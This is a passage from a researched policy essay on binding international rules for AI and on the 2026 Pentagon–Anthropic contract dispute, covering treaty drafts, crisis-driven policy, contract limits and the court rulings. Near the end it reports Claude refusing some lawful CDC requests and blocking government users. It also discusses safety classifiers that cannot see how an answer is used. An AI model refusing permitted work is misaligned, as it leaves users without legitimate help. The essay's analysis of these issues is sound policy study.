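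Each state would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared facility open to inspectors. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run in writing. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because better methods would undermine the limits. If a state or group tried to build superintelligence, parties could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

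The United States and China would initially make up the treaty's Executive Council, which decides by consensus. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about public authority, because two governments would hold a veto over rules meant for everyone. An earlier version of the treaty, *Article III* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a conference of all the parties set overall policy.

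Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead in AI and some of the technology's benefits, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. The plan also would not settle whether a machine may choose a human target, since an army could train a small targeting model for a drone without coming near the plan's limits.

### Rules that can be amended

Critics expect early rules to be wrong, and the proposals give some support to this view. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which cap the number of calculations used to train a model. The caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference, although the people proposing them broadly want the same thing.

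Supporters reply that states can keep the rules narrow and amend them. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, and the parties would review the whole treaty every three years. A state could leave with 12 months' notice. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances after four months, roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke also recommends a fixed initial period in which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits.

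Binding rules are harder to amend in practice than in principle. MIRI's emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them, so either Washington or Beijing could block an update. If training methods kept improving threefold a year despite the research ban, a computing limit left unchanged for three years would allow the equivalent of 27 times as much training. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would need much less updating, because it would apply to any AI system, however developers had trained it. The reply that rules can be amended therefore works better for bans on particular uses than for limits on computing.

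Critics also doubt that states will sign, and the failure to agree on treaty negotiations in November 2026 supports that doubt. MIRI's plan avoids the need for consensus among 128 states by starting with the United States and China, and MIRI expects that a crisis or near miss could change minds quickly. The two countries would work up to the full draft in steps. They would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials and give notice of major training runs. Binding limits would follow only once they had begun testing ways to check compliance.

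## The case for preparing now and binding later

Hiring experts, building tests and drafting treaty language all take years, but governments can do most of this work before states agree on what to forbid. Two proposals from spring 2026 would start this work immediately and leave most limits for later, but for different reasons. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that strict limits would be a mistake at this stage. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) would welcome binding rules but see almost no chance that states will agree on them.

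### Build the capacity and leave the limits

Winter and Bullock work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They start from the possibility that "transformative AI", which would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will arrive within ten years. They argue that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, but that a technology of such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that a competent regulator takes years to build.

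Proponents of preparing now would still hold off on strict rules, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. One of their examples is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wrote it to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

In the meantime, developers of the most advanced models would report safety results and security measures to a government office and publish the less sensitive parts. Auditors would check these reports, and the law would protect employees who warned officials about a serious danger. Governments would test models themselves and hire more experts than they need now, perhaps with a reserve corps of outsiders for emergencies. Winter and Bullock say a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

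Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the two would spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". They reason that if the stakes are as high as they were in the Industrial Revolution, a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing can still be worth paying for. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, and they think even Britain spends far too little.

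When supporters of binding later do want rules, they prefer if-then commitments, which take effect only after a specified trigger. For example, a law could require extra security once tests showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Supporters also want agencies to be able to update a law's definitions. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model it was built on. California would have needed a new statute to lower the threshold.

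This plan is mainly for American and European regulators. Winter and Bullock support sharing information with allies, but they think a treaty banning frontier development would be both unrealistic and bad policy.

Their plan deals better with one half of Collingridge's dilemma than with the other. Testing and reporting would help officials see what to change, but AI would become harder to restrict while they learned. Winter and Bullock point out that rules become entrenched too, and that governments find it hard to change course after choosing the wrong ones.

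### Draft the treaty before the crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues call binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" under present conditions. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it has no incentive to constrain them by treaty. China cannot accept outside access to its companies' model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Many other countries care more about getting the technology than restricting it. Regulators also have far less money than the industry. The EU allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act, while analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest $527 billion in 2026.

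The paper predicts rapid progress only once inaction becomes too harmful, probably after a disaster, much as governments agreed to stalled conventions on nuclear safety after Chernobyl. They would then have little time to negotiate, so diplomats should have drafts ready. Each draft would specify what the agreement covers, what states must do and roughly how they would check compliance. It would also be divided into modules that states could adopt separately. After a biological attack, for example, they could adopt the module on biological weapons and leave the one on finance for later.

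States would also agree in advance on "red lines", the risks from AI that they consider unacceptable, and on what should happen when someone crosses one. Within each country, officials would automatically gain emergency powers when specified conditions were met. They could demand data from a company, temporarily restrict a system and alert other governments, with oversight from the courts and the public. Wilkinson and colleagues leave the thresholds to governments, which would probably disagree about them. With a trigger such as "serious harm caused by AI", people would argue during the emergency about whether AI had caused the harm.

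The paper's precedent for drafting a treaty in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which states agreed to phase down a group of coolant gases. The United States had led work on a draft years before enough governments wanted one, so agreement came fairly quickly once they did. But no sudden disaster prompted the amendment. States were also extending the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which Chesterman calls arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history, and AI has no such treaty to extend.

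Winter and Bullock are warier of emergency powers and chose not to propose expanding them. They think the US government misused such powers in its dispute with Anthropic to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. But they admit that in a real emergency, officials might need to take the same steps quickly, such as cutting off a supplier or making it change a model.

### Why a crisis creates an opening that soon closes

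A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws attention to a problem and makes policy change possible for a time. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, counts an event as a potential focusing event if it is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. Nobody can tell until later how much it focused attention, and Birkland's research looked for effects over the following two years.

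The term comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how the US federal government takes up new issues. Kingdon thought that major change depends on having attention to a problem, a workable solution and politicians who want to adopt it at the same time. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that these move at different speeds. Attention can jump to a new problem overnight, while a solution may need years of papers, hearings and revisions before enough people accept it. Advocates therefore have to develop the solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to, and most openings close before anyone uses them.

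Sometimes another crisis takes over the news. Opponents can also close the opening on purpose, by slowing the process until the alarm fades and people start discussing what the remedy would cost, or by disputing what happened. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which by all accounts killed nobody, supporters of nuclear power argued that the backup systems had worked. An AI company could make the same argument about an accident that its safeguards stopped halfway.

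Research on New York City after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, listed by Surminski, found that whether a disaster prompts action may depend heavily on planning and organisational capacity. This is partly because the emergency limits what officials can consider.

### What three crises left behind

When the American mortgage market collapsed in 2007–08 and banks around the world began to fail, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to respond. They lent to banks, guaranteed them or bailed them out. Governments then made the G20, a group of large economies, their main forum for economic policy and turned the Financial Stability Forum into a stronger Financial Stability Board. They also adopted the Basel III capital standards and a scoring system for the biggest banks. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more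 capital, so finance already has the kind of trigger that Wilkinson and colleagues want for AI.

The G20 and the Financial Stability Board still do this work almost 20 years later. The capital rules are less settled because Basel III is not a treaty and each country has to write it into its own regulations. In March 2026 US regulators withdrew their 2023 proposal and issued new ones (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). In December the Federal Reserve was still preparing its final version (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). Poorer countries had little say in the post-crisis rules, although the crash had hurt them too.

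In May 2017, WannaCry, ransomware that locked victims' files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit about a third of the trusts in Britain's National Health Service. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. Experts at Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated informally with companies. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by buying a web domain.

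After WannaCry, Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks. Very little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority or a plan. Wilkinson and colleagues say WannaCry helped clarify that hospitals are off limits, but UN experts had already drawn up norms for cyberspace by 2015.

COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of the full death toll range from 19 to 36 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) had emergency procedures but no means of enforcing them. It declared an emergency in January 2020, but governments chose their own responses, from Sweden's mostly voluntary measures to China's mandatory quarantines. They blamed each other for the outbreak and competed for vaccines.

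The Chatham House paper treats COVID-19 as the failure that AI governance must avoid. Yet of the three crises, only COVID-19 led to a new binding treaty. The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the emergency began. They have not finished its annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them, and now aim to finish it by May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). One of the agreement's architects had already warned in September about the delays, in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

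Three cases are too few to show what made the difference. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most useful when it hurts all the major powers equally, has a clear cause, falls in a field with trusted experts and has an institution ready to respond. A market crash set off by AI trading systems might meet all four conditions. A drone that killed the wrong people probably wouldn't, because one side would have launched it and the two sides would argue over whether a person or the software had picked the target. If the paper is right, preparing for a crisis will help less with autonomous weapons than with financial or cyber risks.

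### What waiting could cost

An example with invented numbers shows when preparation is worthwhile. Suppose a new AI capability has a 30% chance of proving dangerous. If it does and governments act too late, it causes 100 units of harm. A timely rule prevents that harm but imposes a burden of 20 units in lost benefits and enforcement. Governments that wait bear this burden only if the danger appears.

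| Policy | Chance of acting too late | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind now | 0% | 20 | 20 |
| Wait | 80% | 0.3 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) | 25.2 |
| Wait, with better luck | 50% | 0.3 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) | 18 |
| Prepare at a cost of 2, then bind if needed | 20% | 2 + 0.3 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20) | 12.8 |

Waiting has an advantage because in seven cases out of ten, the danger never appears and nobody bears the cost of a rule. Waiting has a lower expected cost than binding now as long as the chance of acting too late stays below about 58%. Preparation keeps this advantage and makes acting too late less likely. It would be worth its cost of 2 even if it cut that chance by only nine percentage points.

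Binding now becomes cheaper than preparing if the danger has more than a 50% chance of arising, or if the harm would cost more than 220. For a harm of 1,000, preparing costs 66.8, while a rule today still costs 20. This is awkward for Winter and Bullock because their argument depends on enormous stakes. They would probably reply that the benefits of AI may be just as enormous, so a premature rule could cost far more than 20.

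The table's figures also depend on the assumption that an early rule works. If a rule written today had a one in four chance of failing to cover the danger, the expected loss from binding now would be 27.5, which is more than the loss from waiting.

It also assumes that states can agree on binding rules now. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, and failure means waiting with an 80% chance of acting too late, the average loss from trying is 24.7, barely less than from waiting. States could prepare while they negotiated, which would make sense if the potential harm was large enough to justify a rule today.

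Finally, the table leaves out what it takes to get governments to act. If they always need a smaller disaster first, the comparison has to include the cost of that disaster. Once it costs more than 30, preparing now and binding after it is worse than binding now. A test that reveals the danger in a laboratory costs much less, so Winter and Bullock's testing and reporting would be valuable to Wilkinson and colleagues too.

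### If the crisis is the wrong kind

Some disasters, such as the irreversible ones that worry Scher and colleagues, would leave nobody able to use a treaty prepared in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach "explicitly second-best". If-then commitments address this problem better, because the trigger can be a failed safety test or a whistleblower's report instead of a death toll. But a trigger works automatically only if a legislature or a group of states has already made it law. An if-then commitment with legal force is therefore a binding rule agreed in advance, and its supporters would have to get it passed without a crisis to help them.

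A crisis can also produce bad rules. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the commission that investigated the attacks started work more than a year later. Many of the Act's provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years, according to Birkland, and the crisis allowed them to pass. The Act is therefore hard to square with the argument, made by supporters of preparation, that governments write bad rules in a crisis when they have nothing better ready. So it matters who writes the drafts and who can criticise them beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues want poorer countries to help shape the rules this time. Drafts could also expire after a few years unless states chose to renew them.

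Winter and Bullock face a related objection, that a government with more capacity to regulate will regulate too soon or turn on its critics. They reply that most of their measures give officials knowledge rather than power, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Bullock (2026) published a shorter version of the argument in July, and one reader doubted that the approach could work in the United States now. The Supreme Court had just ruled that the Federal Trade Commission, which has policed technology companies, was no longer independent of the president. The reader thought this would make it very hard to build an expert staff.

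A crisis that could bring states to agree on binding rules may never come. Harm can build up slowly, as it has with climate change, where Chesterman says action is difficult despite fairly clear scientific agreement. People can also draw different lessons from a sudden event. After the shooting at Columbine High School in 1999, Americans variously blamed guns, video games, parents and schools. Congress responded to school shootings mainly with harsher penalties and money for school security, which it had the power to provide. The AI incidents of 2026 have not yet led to a treaty.

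Much of the preparation would be useful even if no binding rules followed. Officials who can test a model can write a better contract for it, or a better national law. A draft treaty that nobody adopts is worth much less, and governments that never intend to bind themselves can go on drafting for years. Winter and Bullock urge people who want stricter rules to support the measures the two propose in the meantime, as the most that is politically realistic. But they don't say how much evidence would justify moving from preparing to regulating. The CCW's members have at least set a timetable for autonomous weapons.

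## Whether contracts can limit military AI

The US military is already buying AI while diplomats draft rules for it, so many of the current limits on military AI are contract terms. In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested how well such terms hold. Anthropic's terms had barred two military uses of Claude for about two years. When the Pentagon no longer wanted those terms, it signed with OpenAI within hours and moved to exclude Anthropic from defence work.

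### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Most of this history comes from the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

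Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made this demand general policy in his January 2026 memo on any-lawful-use clauses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

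Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He objected to autonomous warfare mainly on technical grounds, saying Claude was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

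Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which excludes a supplier from government work on security grounds. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defence needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous for the military to use and indispensable to it.

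Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase Claude out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. He signed the formal finding on 3 March.

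OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as Tillipman recounts. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. By 2 March Altman had announced amendments, including a ban on intentional domestic surveillance. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

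Michael kept negotiating with Anthropic after the formal finding. On 4 March he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued five days later.

### Who can enforce a term, and when

Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook with standard clauses and a set procedure for disputes. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a type of deal that Congress allows for research and prototypes and that is exempt from most of the rulebook. Other military AI deals appear to take the same form, based on press reports. OpenAI has not said which form its agreement takes.

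The form of agreement matters most in a dispute. Under an ordinary contract, the government can order changes or cancel for its own convenience. A supplier that objects must usually keep working and claim compensation later under the Contract Disputes Act. That law does not cover other transaction agreements, so the supplier has only the rights it negotiated. In principle, these could be stronger than the usual ones. For example, the parties could agree that an arbitrator with a security clearance will rule on a disputed use within 48 hours. But the Pentagon would have to accept such a term, and since January its policy has been to remove vendors' restrictions.

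Enforcement is harder still when a model reaches the military through another company. Claude runs on classified networks inside the Maven Smart System, a platform from the defence contractor Palantir. This arrangement involves at least two agreements, one between the Pentagon and Palantir and another between Palantir and Anthropic. The restrictions may be in the second, which the Pentagon did not sign.

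If an officer used Claude through Maven to monitor thousands of Americans, Anthropic would have to learn of it from Palantir, a whistleblower or a newspaper, because it could not see the officer's prompts. Its complaint might then be against Palantir, which had agreed to the usage policy, and Palantir would have to confront its own customer. Anthropic could try to withdraw Claude altogether, but neither that nor any money a court awarded a year later would undo the monitoring.

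Judge Lin described the military usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Once Claude was running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic could not change it or shut it down. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but it could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores. So Anthropic could not directly check whether the Pentagon obeyed the two restrictions while they applied.

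A vendor that cannot see how the military uses its product can only ask, and asking can also be risky. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified it as the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the episode as a reason for distrust in the four-page memo that justified the designation.

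### A ban in plain words, or a limit borrowed from the law

Anthropic wanted its contract to name two forbidden uses. OpenAI agreed to limits that depend largely on existing laws and Pentagon policies.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
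| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Who interprets the limit | Anthropic wanted a say | The Pentagon, at least at first |
| Technical enforcement | None once the model is running | Cloud service with filters that OpenAI runs |
| Pentagon's response | Excluded the company | Accepted the terms |

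If the government loosened a surveillance rule next year, Anthropic's ban would stay the same, but OpenAI's would narrow unless its contract is tied to the law as it stood at signing, as OpenAI says it is.

Borrowing contract terms from the law has advantages because military lawyers already know the rules, which are the same for every vendor. If five companies each wrote their own definition of mass surveillance, an analyst would have to check which company's model they were using before typing a question.

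A ban in plain words also needs interpreting. "Lethal autonomous warfare" clearly covers a drone that picks and kills a target by itself, but it's less clear whether the phrase covers software that proposes a hundred targets an hour for an officer to approve. Much of the dispute was about whether Anthropic or the Pentagon should decide such cases.

Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting helps his side. He recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that the Pentagon would have to call them, in real time, for permission to cross one of their red lines. If he remembered correctly, a commander under missile attack might have had to wait for a company to answer the phone. However, the call would have made an existing ban more flexible, because without it the use would have been forbidden. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

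### The word "intentionally"

OpenAI's amended clause opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", lists several of them, including the Fourth Amendment, and then forbids anyone to "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. This opening could mean that the ban reinforces the law, or that the ban does not cover surveillance the law permits. Tillipman leans towards the second reading because the rest of the published language also ties OpenAI's limits to rules that the government interprets.

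The word "intentionally" narrows the ban further. An analyst might ask the model to trace a foreign arms dealer's contacts through a huge set of phone records and get back profiles of 400 Americans, with their addresses and daily movements. The analyst only meant to investigate the dealer, so the Pentagon could argue that nobody had intentionally used the system for domestic surveillance. Yet the analyst's agency would still hold the profiles, and anyone could have predicted that the search would produce some.

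There is a decent reason to include the word, since without it an agency might break its contract whenever an American's name turned up in a foreign intelligence report. American surveillance law also distinguishes targeting people from picking up their messages by accident.

Tillipman thinks a better clause could either define domestic surveillance to include by-products that the user should have foreseen, or set rules for handling them. The published text does neither. Handling rules might require the analyst to seal the 400 profiles and get a lawyer's approval before opening any.

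Anthropic had worried about a similar gap. It told the Pentagon that using Claude for domestic surveillance could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", which a ban on intentional surveillance would not prevent.

### What a cloud service adds

OpenAI's wording is weaker than Anthropic's, but its technical position is stronger. OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud, controls access to them, and has employees with security clearances involved in the work. It also uses classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for forbidden uses. Tillipman considers this "safety stack", as OpenAI calls it, perhaps the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it could stop a forbidden use before it happened. It could also let OpenAI notice a breach, which Anthropic had no direct way to do.

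A classifier checks what people type, which may not show how they will use the answer. A request to rank vehicles by military value could come from an analyst writing a report or from software that passes the ranking straight to a drone. Restricting the model to the cloud may keep it off the drone, but it can still draw up target lists on a server. Claude was doing this through Maven during the US campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites.

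The contract permits all lawful uses but lets OpenAI run filters, and it is also unclear what happens if a filter blocks a lawful use. In his memo, Hegseth told officials to prefer models without restrictions that could limit lawful military uses, which suggests how the Pentagon would resolve the conflict. Tillipman reads that instruction as covering technical filters as well as contract terms. Altman told his staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to promise the Pentagon whatever it wanted. If he is right, OpenAI can keep its filters only while its models are clearly better than those of less demanding vendors.

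The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause that would resolve the conflict in the government's favor. The draft requires vendors to allow any lawful government purpose and bars AI systems from refusing an analysis because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". A company whose filter blocked a lawful request could therefore be breaking its contract.

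### Whether a vendor should be able to stop an operation

The government replies that a vendor should never be able to switch off a system that troops are using. Soldiers may have seconds to react, and people could die if a filter refuses their request or an executive with moral objections withdraws the service. Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, supported the government in court. He wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a "company may criticize the government and decline its business," but he thinks a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses leaves the military unsure whether a critical system will work.

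This is a good principle, but there was little evidence that Anthropic threatened it. Michael's memo warned that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. In court the government offered no evidence for this and stopped relying on it. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build restrictions into a future version. The Pentagon tests each version before use, but according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026), the lawyers said AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that it could not evaluate them as it would hardware. That is a reasonable worry about any vendor, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models.

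AI models sometimes refuse requests unexpectedly. In 2025, the standard commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the record suggests that anyone at the agency thought the refusals were malicious. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted that Claude's restrictions had blocked government users more than once. A model could therefore refuse a military user's request at a bad moment even if the vendor had no way to switch it off.

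OpenAI's deal does not fit the principle well. Tillipman thinks the Pentagon accepted the deal's terms because they removed the risk of a vendor disabling a system during an operation. The terms may do that legally, since the Pentagon decides what is lawful. But OpenAI runs both the model and its filters, which gives it more technical power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had over a model it could not access.

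A contract could protect military operations and still limit how the AI is used. The vendor could promise not to interrupt service during an operation and to give six months' notice before leaving. In return, the government could rule out certain uses and let an inspector with a security clearance check the logs afterwards. Amodei's offer to help with a handover was a step toward such a contract. The danger to troops is a strong reason to forbid sudden shutdowns, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon needed to be free to use Claude for mass surveillance.

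### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. It won one case and lost the other.

The California case concerned Section 3252, a military purchasing law that grew out of fears in 2010 about attacks on the Pentagon's computer systems. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. Hegseth also had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed which alternatives he had considered.

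Judge Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In his post, a day after Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael complained in his memo about Anthropic's conduct in the press. Lin reasoned that officials who truly feared sabotage would have been unlikely to keep negotiating a contract. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked.

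On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case dealt with the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law is broader, as Bot Mutiny explains in a summary that quotes the opinion at length, and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions because it could not rely on models "trapped in amber".

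Katsas also wrote of a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and make important missions fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. It also found that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since put its case to Hegseth and lost.

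Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, whereas Anthropic had put its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
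|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by any person, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government punished public criticism | The Pentagon acted on a refused contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | A later chance to respond was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside, along with the wider bans | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain stands |

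The two readings of the law are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's view of the narrower definition. The courts disagree more seriously about why the government acted. Lin was also reviewing Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which went far beyond what a dispute over one contract term would explain. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion, which the contract dispute explains more easily.

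The government's own lawyers had already backed away from the wider ban in Hegseth's post. They told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other customers. Under the Section 3252 designation, contractors could even use it to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal briefing on the case.

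The rulings leave civilian agencies free to use Claude but keep it out of the Pentagon's systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Kevin Frazier also criticized the majority in Lawfare, writing that it relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling although Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the lawsuit database Clearinghouse (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

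### What the contract route achieved

Agreeing a contract was faster than going to court. OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed terms in days and amended them by the following Monday. The courts took about six months to rule on Anthropic's exclusion, even though the D.C. Circuit had agreed to expedite the case. In April, that court refused to suspend the exclusion in the meantime, after weighing financial harm to "a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

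Contracts also produced fairly specific terms, such as the exclusion of the National Security Agency from one company's service. Few treaty proposals would go into that much detail. Contractual limits can also last a long time if the buyer doesn't mind them. Anthropic's two restrictions lasted about two years, during which its government customers praised Claude and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance.

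The public learned a great deal mostly because the talks failed. Newspapers, employees and customers could put pressure on OpenAI only once the dispute was public. Anthropic's lawsuit then brought private emails and the Pentagon's reasoning into the court record. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms in January, outsiders might have learned almost nothing. OpenAI has still published only parts of its agreement.

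Future disputes may get less attention. The D.C. Circuit's ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disagreements with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, also warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

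The biggest weakness of contracts is that they bind only the parties who sign them. Anthropic's refusal stopped the Pentagon from using Claude as it wished, but the Pentagon could still look for another company to supply AI for the same uses. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Each vendor then faces a version of the prisoner's dilemma. They might all prefer that none of them supply AI for mass surveillance, but a company that refuses alone loses the business and may not prevent the surveillance.

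Refusing can also be expensive. Before Lin blocked the bans, more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. The company feared that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to win in court.

Anthropic kept some influence because the government still wanted its technology. In April 2026, White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. According to press reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. Such bargaining power depends on having the best product and would disappear if a rival caught up.

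Tillipman calls this approach "regulation by contract" and considers it flexible but badly inadequate. Contracts lack the public debate and durability of statutes, and she doubts that procurement officials are the right people to decide questions about surveillance and lethal force. The administration is also removing procurement rules that no statute requires, which leaves more to be negotiated in each contract. Her criticism seems right about the basic limits of contracts, but it is less persuasive against using them to supplement statutes, because a filter or an audit right can help enforce a rule that Congress has already made.

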